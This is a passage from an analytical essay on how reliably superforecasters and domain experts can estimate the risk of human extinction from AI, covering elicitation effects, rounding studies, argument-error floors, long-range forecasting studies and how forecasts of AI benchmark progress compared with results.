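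Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, makes the same point about AI in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He says that speakers at congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say how large they think it is.

People can misunderstand numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. But without the number, listeners would probably have assumed that an optimist put the chance close to zero.

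*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* proposes doing without probabilities. People would suggest ideas, criticise them and act on whichever best survives, spending more time on more important decisions. Criticism can eliminate bad plans, but a government also has to decide how much to spend on the plans that survive, and how important a danger is depends partly on how likely it is.

How accurate a probability needs to be depends on the policy. Suppose a government values each life at $1 million, so the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $8,000 trillion. A safety measure that costs $10 billion and halves the risk of extinction is worth buying if the risk is above 2.5 in a million. A halt to AI development that costs $50 trillion and halves the risk is worth it only if the risk is above 1.25%. The safety measure is therefore worth buying at either the superforecasters' estimate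 of 0.38% or the experts' 3%, but the halt is worth it only at the experts' estimate. These calculations also assume that somebody knows a policy would halve the risk. A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that this is especially hard to know for AI, because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them, so there is no clear baseline without safety work.

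Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is sensible advice, and cheap measures could satisfy it. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Another reader asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, and whether policies shouldn't also have to work well if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor promise an argument in a later instalment, but their case against forecasts applies to this prediction too.

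### How people come up with small numbers

People tend to treat very unlikely events as impossible, but they often give such an event too much weight when asked to think about it. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, calls this the "Heisenberg effect" of forecasting, in which asking about a tiny risk can change the answer.

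More detail can also lower an estimate. Psychologists have found that people judge an outcome *less* likely after learning the probability of each way it could happen. If an outcome can happen in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a 5% chance, its total probability is 50%, but a person who has just seen ten small numbers may give a much lower answer. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. They tested whether people were misinterpreting the probabilities they were shown.

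The form of the question can matter far more than this. Alongside the XPT, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, then went back to the same people with a different version of the questions. The second version gave ten examples of known probabilities, such as a one-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a one-in-10-million chance that a newborn will become US president. It then asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answers were:

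| Extinction by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X", with examples |
|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. At least half of the answers must have been that low, so a few confused people could not have caused the drop. The higher median would justify both the $10 billion measure and the $50 trillion halt, but the lower one would justify neither.

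The new version changed both the format and the examples, so the comparison can't separate their effects. According to Rodriguez and Harris, Karger's team later removed the lowest examples, and several people then chose the lowest number that remained. These respondents may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list. If so, neither 2% nor one in 30 million is a considered estimate.

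As of September 2024, the Institute had not tried the second version on superforecasters or experts. The effect would probably be smaller for them because they are more used to probabilities. But even an effect 6,000 times smaller would lower their answers by a factor of 100, much more than the eightfold gap between the two groups.

Researchers can test which format works better by asking questions with known answers. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised it to one in 70,000. The true figure is about one in 50,000. The Institute was running a large experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers, though Karger didn't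 know whether this would hold up. Morris also describes plans to check whether top forecasters' answers about tiny probabilities are consistent, and to test them in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known. Such experiments could show that a format helps people express small probabilities accurately, but not that they know the right probability for an AI outcome.

### How fine are superforecasters' distinctions?

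The best evidence that small differences between probabilities carry information comes from the US intelligence tournaments. Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions and rounded them to measure the loss of accuracy. In one test, they divided the probability scale into seven equal bins, as US intelligence analysts did with phrases such as "very unlikely", and moved each forecast to the middle of its bin. Forecasts of 1% and 13% both became about 7%.

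Rounding did the most damage to superforecasters' forecasts at the two ends of the scale:

| Original forecast | Average increase in superforecasters' Brier scores | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14% | 85.8% | 32.2% |
| 15–28% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| 29–42% | 7.0% | 4.1% |
| 43–56% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

Part of this pattern comes from measuring the damage from rounding as a percentage. If an event has a 1% chance, rounding the forecast to 7% adds 0.0036 to the expected Brier score, an increase of 36%. Rounding 44% to 50% also adds 0.0036, but that is only a 1.5% increase because the score was much higher to begin with. Still, rounding would not have made superforecasters' Brier scores so much worse if their choices between 1% and 13% had been arbitrary.

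Ordinary forecasters did less well. Across all participants, rounding forecasts of 0–14% worsened the average Brier score by 3.4% but slightly improved the median. It improved both the average and the median log score. Many people were evidently too confident that unlikely events would not happen. About 19% of all forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, although some of these may have been made when the answer was already nearly certain.

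"Small" in this study means a few percent. For the log score, Friedman and colleagues had to replace forecasts of 0% with 1%, so that test can't assess smaller probabilities. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 levels of probability, each roughly nine percentage points wide. This may understate their ability, since finer distinctions are hard to detect with a limited number of questions. But 0.38% and 3% would both fall in the lowest level. The forecasts were also for only 76 days ahead on average, so the study gives little reason to trust the difference between 0.38% and 3% for the year 2100.

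### Doubt about the argument sets a floor

Even a careful calculation of a tiny risk may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe *if the argument behind it is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

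Suppose a calculation gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument behind it is wrong, in which case the risk would be 1%. The case where the argument is right contributes about 0.000001 to the total risk, and the case where it is wrong contributes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The total is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the calculated risk. A more precise calculation, or one that gave an even smaller number, would hardly change the total.

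A 1% chance of error is not unusually high. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1–1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

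An argument can also fail because its theory is wrong or its model leaves out something important. If the theory, the model and the calculation each have a 99% chance of being adequate, there is about a 3% chance that at least one is not. Yet *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on catastrophic risks. No human argument is reliable enough to show that the overall chance of a disaster is that low.

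Doubt about an argument could just as well lower a calculated risk of 50% as raise it, but it will usually raise a calculated risk of one in a billion, because almost any alternative is higher. For the same reason, someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should say about 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the log score's harsh penalty for low forecasts encourages unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the score actually rewards reporting the average, which is the correct probability for someone with those beliefs.

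Another of their objections is more serious: no model can give the probability that the model itself is wrong, or the risk if it is. Both numbers have to come from judgment, and the floor depends heavily on them. If a calculation gives one in a million, the overall risk is:

| Risk if the argument is wrong | 0.1% chance it is wrong | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0002% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
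| 1% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The largest figure is about 5,000 times the smallest, so the formula can't replace a forecast, but it is a useful check on very low ones. Someone who accepts the survey's median of one in 30 million, but allows a 1% chance that their reasoning about AI is wrong, would have to put the risk of extinction in that case below one in 300,000. That is lower than the risk of death by lightning. The superforecasters' 0.38% is much easier to defend. Someone could reach it by giving their argument that AI cannot cause extinction a 10% chance of being wrong, and putting the risk in that case at 3.8%. The same doubts would change the experts' 3% less because it is already higher.

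A second argument that an event is unlikely can lower the floor on its probability if it does not depend on the first. Suppose each argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the event has a 1% chance of happening if the arguments are wrong. One argument gives a floor of one in 10,000. If a second argument's errors are independent of the first's, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000, and the floor falls to one in a million. Independent arguments are hard to find for AI. For example, a person might expect progress to be slow and also expect governments to notice any danger in time to stop it. But if progress is fast, governments will have less time to notice, so the second argument is most likely to fail when the first does.

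## Does forecasting skill carry over to new subjects and longer horizons?

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about world politics, most of which resolved within a year. Anyone who relies on their forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 assumes that superforecasters are also accurate about a different subject and about events decades away. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption.

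### Accuracy from one year to the next

Forecasters who were accurate in one year of the US intelligence tournament tended to be accurate in the next. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 across all the project's forecasters, and says about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next. Both figures come from *Superforecasting*, a 2015 book by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner.

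With a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, regression to the mean should leave an above-average forecaster with about two-thirds of their lead the next year. Someone two standard deviations above the mean in one year would average 1.3 standard deviations above it in the next.

Superforecasters kept their title more often than the correlation of 0.65 alone would predict. If scores followed a bell curve and keeping the title meant finishing in the top 2% again, only about 27% would have kept it, rather than 70%. One likely reason for the difference is their elite teams, whose members shared more news and asked each other more questions, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) report in *How generalizable is good judgment?* that superforecasters became more accurate on these teams. The rule for keeping the title may also have been looser than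 a top-2% finish. The correlation is better evidence of individual skill than the 70% retention rate, because it covers all forecasters, few of whom were on elite teams.

### Past scores and personal traits

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) compared how well past scores and personal traits predict a forecaster's future accuracy. The data came from a later IARPA tournament that assigned people to research groups at random, so no group could attract the best forecasters. In 2018, 326 volunteers chose from 188 questions on subjects such as the price of gold and Mexico's presidential election. In 2019, 547 paid online workers chose from 398 questions. Questions stayed open for two to three months on average.

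Himmelstein and colleagues split each year's questions into an earlier and a later half. Forecasters' scores on the two halves correlated at 0.36 to 0.40 in 2018 and 0.54 to 0.66 in 2019, depending on the scoring method. Paid workers answered about 55 questions each and volunteers about 14, so luck probably had less effect on the workers' scores.

Participants took tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge before they started forecasting. The results, together with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters in 2018 and 11% in 2019. Himmelstein and colleagues then calculated each person's record at regular intervals as questions resolved and used it to predict accuracy on later questions. Once 20 questions had resolved, past performance was a better predictor than the tests.

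The predictions kept improving with more data. The best model explained 57% of the differences between forecasters with 80 resolved questions in 2018, and 53% with 200 in 2019. It accounted for how early people made their forecasts and gave more weight to questions that separated good forecasters from poor ones. A model that used simpler average scores explained 34% in 2018 and 41% in 2019.

"Past performance" in these models includes effort. In 2018, until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted their later accuracy better than their scores did. People who often revise their forecasts tend to be more accurate, but this habit may help less on a question about 2100, because most of the relevant news will arrive long after people have to act on the forecast.

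Giving more weight to the forecasters identified as better improved the group's combined forecasts modestly. In 2018, it lowered the average Brier score from 0.271 to 0.236 (on the scale from 0 to 2), a 13% improvement. Weights based only on the tests lowered it to 0.239. In 2019, the best weights lowered the score by 5%. All these results come from predicting accuracy on more questions of the same kind, and Himmelstein and colleagues say it is an open question how well they would generalise to other subjects.

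### Is there a general forecasting skill?

Forecasting skill carries over between topics within world politics. Mellers and colleagues grouped the Good Judgment Project's questions by region, by answer format and by how long they stayed open, then scored each forecaster on each group. In passages quoted by AI Impacts, they report that people who were accurate on one group of questions tended to be accurate on the others, and that a single factor explained a large share of the variation.

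In a 2017 study, Mellers and colleagues looked for the same skill outside forecasting. They gave superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates two surveys, six months apart. The first survey had 173 superforecasters and the second had 67. One problem asked for the chance that a woman with a positive screening test has breast cancer. In her group, 1% of women have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without.

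Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 also test positive. The chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer is therefore 80/1,030, or 7.8%. People often answer 80% because they ignore how rare the disease is.

| Share who answered correctly | Superforecasters | Ordinary forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer problem | 40% | 18% | 11% |
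| Similar problem about an HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Choosing the more informative of two medical tests | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Refusing a test that could not change the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |

Superforecasters came first or tied for first on every task. Combined scores on the two surveys had correlations of 0.46 and 0.60 with being a superforecaster. Correcting for measurement error raised these correlations to 0.73 and about 0.8.

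The comparison probably overstates the role of talent, since the ordinary forecasters worked alone and received no training in probability. The tasks were puzzles that supplied all the necessary facts, so they did not test whether superforecasters could predict events in an unfamiliar field. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) cites the study as a reason to use accurate forecasters on other analytical problems. That is reasonable for problems like the puzzles, but a forecast about AI also depends on facts and theories that nobody can supply.

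The breast cancer problem also gives some reason to doubt superforecasters' judgment of rare events. Although they had all the numbers, 60% of them got it wrong. Their wrong answers were off by an average of 44 percentage points, about as much as the other groups' wrong answers. The base rate in the problem was 1%, higher than the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI.

A tournament takes months to identify good forecasters. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour alternative that combines real forecasting questions with reasoning tasks, such as continuing a pattern, using base rates and updating a probability on new evidence. Test scores explain 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy (a correlation of about 0.87). The top fifth of test-takers were about as accurate as known superforecasters, and two-thirds of the superforecasters who took the test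 scored above the 75th percentile.

The reasoning tasks predict accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence, but without the forecasting questions they explain only around 40% of the variance. The forecasting questions take a month or more to resolve, so the full result isn't available until then.

Researchers can validate such a test only on ordinary events, because they need to learn the outcomes soon and enough of the events have to happen to distinguish skilled forecasters from people who always give a probability of zero. A high score is therefore good evidence of skill on the next hundred political or economic questions, but no direct evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

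### Does calibration training transfer?

Calibration learned in one subject may not carry over to another. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, tested this on 54 students and recent graduates in petroleum engineering. For each quantity, such as the number of countries the Nile crosses, participants gave a low and a high estimate that they were 80% confident contained the answer. A calibrated person's ranges would contain the answer 80% of the time.

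After a general-knowledge test, 25 people received feedback on how overconfident they had been and how to correct it. The other 29 received none. Everyone then took a second general-knowledge test and a test on petroleum engineering.

The trained group's ranges contained the answer 42% of the time before the feedback and 59% afterwards. On petroleum engineering, they contained it only 50% of the time, almost the same as the untrained group's ranges. About half of the improvement seems to have carried over when measured against the trained group's own starting point, but none when measured against the untrained group. Babadimas and colleagues say this conflict prevents any strong conclusion, except that if the training did transfer, much of its benefit was lost.

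The researchers suggest that participants did not recognise the engineering questions as the same kind of problem, even though the format was identical. They cite a 1980 experiment in which calibration training helped with similar tasks but not with dissimilar ones.

This is weak evidence about superforecasters, who have far more practice than a student who has read one feedback document. The groups were also small, and 72% of the untrained group had already studied calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group. But the result shows that an organisation should not assume people will be calibrated about AI just because they are calibrated about elections. It could check by asking them AI questions that resolve soon.

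### Top forecasters and domain experts

In their review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb found little evidence for the common belief that superforecasters beat experts in the experts' own fields. They are 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models, but they found surprisingly few studies that compared forecasters with experts. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. In an unpublished extension of that study, the only one to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%.

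The Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts was 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. The method drew on thousands of ordinary participants as well as a few dozen superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records, and then moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. The famous version of this figure credits the advantage to superforecasters, and Mellers and colleagues repeat it in their 2017 paper, citing a study by Goldstein and others. But the Goldstein study did not test superforecasters separately, as a reader of the review pointed out and a representative of Good Judgment Inc. later confirmed.

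The analysts forecast through a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The market apparently had little trading, which tends to make prices less accurate. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters did about as well as the analysts when they also used a prediction market. A simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the 30% difference therefore seems to come from how the project combined its forecasts.

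The analysts also may not have been experts on the questions they answered, because intelligence analysts usually specialise and the tournament covered many subjects. Another reader remarks that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the research in the review did not include superforecasters, and that the best results come from combining them with experts. The first point is correct. The review found hardly any comparisons between superforecasters and experts, so it does not show that experts are as good. For complex technical subjects such as machine learning, technicalities and colleagues suggest, with only 40% confidence, that it might be better to recruit capable researchers who enjoy forecasting than generalists. They also think that neither group has a large advantage, which is consistent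 with the similar accuracy of superforecasters and experts on the XPT questions that have resolved so far.

### Borders and bombs, 25 years ahead

Forecasts usually get worse the further ahead people look, but skill can partly make up for this. In the intelligence tournament, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, according to AI Impacts. But in Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell toward chance by five years out, and *Superforecasting* says there was no evidence that anyone could predict political or economic events ten years ahead, apart from the obvious.

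In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups to forecast events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and by 2022 all of these forecasts could be scored. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The 13 participants in 1988 and the 34 in 1997 judged how likely each of 21 candidate countries was to declare itself a nuclear power. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change or a region would secede.

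Participants counted as experts if they said that the subject was a large part of their professional work. There were 15 experts on nuclear proliferation across the two years and nine on borders. Everyone worked quickly, at roughly one country a minute. The table gives their average Brier scores (on the scale from 0 to 1) beside those of two simple rules:

| | Share that changed | Always say 0% | Always say the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
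|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate rule has an unfair advantage because it uses the number of countries that would change, which nobody could have known in 1997. The nuclear experts still clearly beat it at 10 and 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that did not. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%. One expert wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away.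 India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

Expertise made no difference in forecasting border changes. Both groups did well at short horizons, but at 25 years they only slightly beat the base rate. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering needed to build a bomb follows well-understood principles, while political scientists know much less about what makes borders move. If that is right, long-range skill depends on how good the available theory is as well as on the forecaster.

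The five-year nuclear forecasts show how a low base rate hides skill. Only one of the 42 cases changed, so always forecasting 0% scored as well as the experts and better than the non-experts. The experts could show their advantage only after more countries had changed status.

Even the 25-year result rests on very few events. Five of the 42 cases changed, but they involved only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on both years' lists. Pakistan's tests also followed India's in the same year. Someone who correctly judged South Asia and North Korea would have got nearly everything right. The paper's statistical test counts each country at each horizon as a separate case, 126 in all, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

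Tetlock and colleagues deliberately made the task easy. They chose outcomes that change slowly, and kept only questions for which between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years. They left out countries such as Iceland that were obviously not going to build a nuclear bomb, but most of the remaining countries did not build one either. Someone who knew the situation in 1997 therefore already knew most of the answers for 2022. They attribute any predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". A forecast about AI in 2100 cannot rely on the present in this way, because few people on either side expect AI to stay as it is.

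Over longer horizons, forecasters also have to work out how risk accumulates. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance is 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. The formula is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ, where f is the chance in one period and T is the number of periods. Most participants who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their later forecasts by less than the formula implies. The nuclear experts came closest to it. The formula assumes a constant risk, but people forecasting AI also have to judge how the risk will change.

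Averaging many people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, probably because disagreements at that horizon were largely random error. This is a reason to prefer a group's average to any one member's forecast, but averaging cannot remove a mistake that the whole group shares.

Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the decline in accuracy and extended them. By these projections, forecasts about borders take just over 50 years to become no better than always saying 50%, while the nuclear experts' forecasts are still better than that after 100 years. But always saying 50% is a very low standard when most things do not change. On the 25-year nuclear questions, it would have scored 0.25, while always saying 0% would have scored 0.12 (lower is better).

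The study also did not include superforecasters, so it cannot show whether a good record on short-term questions predicts accuracy decades later. Tournaments began selecting superforecasters only after 2011, so none can have a 25-year record before the late 2030s.

### A test on nuclear war

The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945. These forecasts come closer to the problem of AI catastrophe than the ones about borders do. The average answers were:

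| | Within 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts on proliferation | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Experts on proliferation | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |

The experts got better scores because no nuclear war happened by 2022, but this is very weak evidence that their forecasts were better. On average, the experts put the chance of 25 years without a war at 89% and the non-experts put it at 82%, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.09. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of no war in that period.

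Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 would have put the experts behind the non-experts, with average Brier scores of 0.85 and 0.73. The experts' success at predicting which countries would build a bomb doesn't show that they are better at predicting whether anyone would use one. The two groups' forecasts for the next century are almost the same, so it would not help to know which group to trust.

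Studies of transfer have covered the same people over successive years, different topics within world politics, and, for a few dozen people, slow-moving events up to 25 years away. None of them shows whether the skill extends to very rare or unprecedented events. Extinction from AI by 2100 is rare by both groups' estimates and has no precedent, and its horizon is longer than that of any forecast scored so far in these studies.

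## How did proven forecasters do on AI questions that have resolved?

Nobody can score the XPT's extinction forecasts yet, but the tournament also asked its superforecasters and experts what AI systems would achieve within a few years. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported scores for the 38 XPT questions that had resolved. On four of them, AI did much better than either group had expected:

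| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the chance a group gave to a result at least as good as the one that occurred, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's figures would average 50% over many questions, because some results would be better than expected and others worse. On four independent questions, such a forecaster would average 9.7% or lower by luck about once in 1,000 tries, and 24.6% or lower about once in 25.

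The four questions were not independent, because better language models raised the scores on all of them. If they count as a single surprise, the odds of it are about one in ten for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts, so the table alone is weaker evidence of bias than it looks.

Earlier contests make bias more likely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one that the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in mid-2021, in which professional superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. Forecasters in his follow-up contest for 2023 also underestimated progress. AI experts underestimated it even more than the forecasters in those contests, the reverse of the XPT result. The tendency to underestimate progress therefore seems more stable than the ranking of the two groups.

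### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate

Across all 38 questions, which covered renewable energy, bioweapons and nuclear weapons as well as AI, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

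The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. Perhaps they did better on AI because they knew more about it, but people who work on a technology may also just tend to expect a lot from it.

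Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

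The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. People can score well on such questions by expecting little change. A person could therefore score well over all 38 questions and still be badly wrong about AI, where expecting little change was a mistake.

### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

One purpose of the XPT was to find out whether people who are accurate in the short run hold different views about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate participants had given much lower risks of extinction than the least accurate, that would have been a reason to trust the lower figures.

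This result rules out a strong correlation but not a modest one. With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% margin of error of about 0.15. Among the 30 or so AI experts, the margin would be about 0.36.

Luck in the scores widens the range further. A score on 38 questions reflects luck as well as skill, and luck weakens the score's correlation with anything else. The correlation with skill itself can be estimated by dividing the measured correlation by the square root of the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill. A measured correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true one of 0.21 if that share is one half, or 0.47 if it is a tenth. Nobody knows the share for the XPT, but it may be low, since people earn nearly the same score on an unlikely event that doesn't happen.

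Combining subjects into one accuracy score could also hide a link between accuracy on AI questions and estimates of AI risk. Suppose people who expect technology to change quickly tend to give higher estimates of AI risk. They would have gained points on the AI benchmark questions and lost points on the hydrogen and carbon capture questions, so their overall accuracy could look average even if their judgment of AI was unusually good.

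A clear correlation would have been hard to interpret too. People who generally expect little to change will do well on questions about things that change slowly, and will also think extinction unlikely. Their accuracy on those questions would not show insight into extinction risk.

### A year in which forecasts were close

A survey from around the start of 2025 gives a more favourable picture. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed forecasts from 421 people who had answered a questionnaire from the website AI Digest. The median forecasts for the end of 2025 compare with the results as follows:

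| Question | Best value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
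| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Four of the five benchmark medians were still too low, but only the ones for Cybench and OSWorld were far off. Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% confident contained the answer. About 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks did, which is almost perfect calibration, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did. The 81% figure may be slightly too high, because Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3%.

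These respondents were unusual. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Those who expected these machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). As in the XPT, short-run accuracy did not show whose broader view of AI was right.

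### Eighteen months of forecasts that were too low

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had done better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

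Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. Todd is a member of the panel.

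Both reviews cover FrontierMath, which helps show why they differ. The AI Digest respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. The LEAP experts answered the same question months later, with more information, but their median was only 31%. Each survey showed respondents a recent best score. AI Digest used 24%, from OpenAI's own test of its o3 model, while LEAP used 19%, from Epoch AI's test of a related model. Both medians are between 1.6 and 1.7 times the score shown, so the different starting scores may explain much of the difference between the forecasts.

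Forecasts for later years were much less accurate. The experts' median forecast for the best score was 55% at the end of 2027 and 75% at the end of 2030. Superforecasters gave similar answers, while the public forecast 38% and 50%. According to Todd, the best score reached 94% in September 2026. The typical expert had given only a one-in-four chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030.

Todd suggests that such misses happen because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. On that curve, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. People who expect the same number of points each year will guess too low while the curve is getting steeper. But the S-curve does not explain the whole FrontierMath result. Between April and December 2025, the best score rose from 19% to 40.7%, which roughly tripled the odds of solving a problem. Tripling the odds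 again over the next eight and a half months would give a score of only about 67%. Progress also sped up, which a forecaster would have had to predict separately.

LEAP's own reports support Todd's general finding:

- In late 2025, the experts' median forecast for a set of hard programming problems, LiveCodeBench Pro, was 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader points out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than it looks.
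- In spring 2026, panelists forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. One model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

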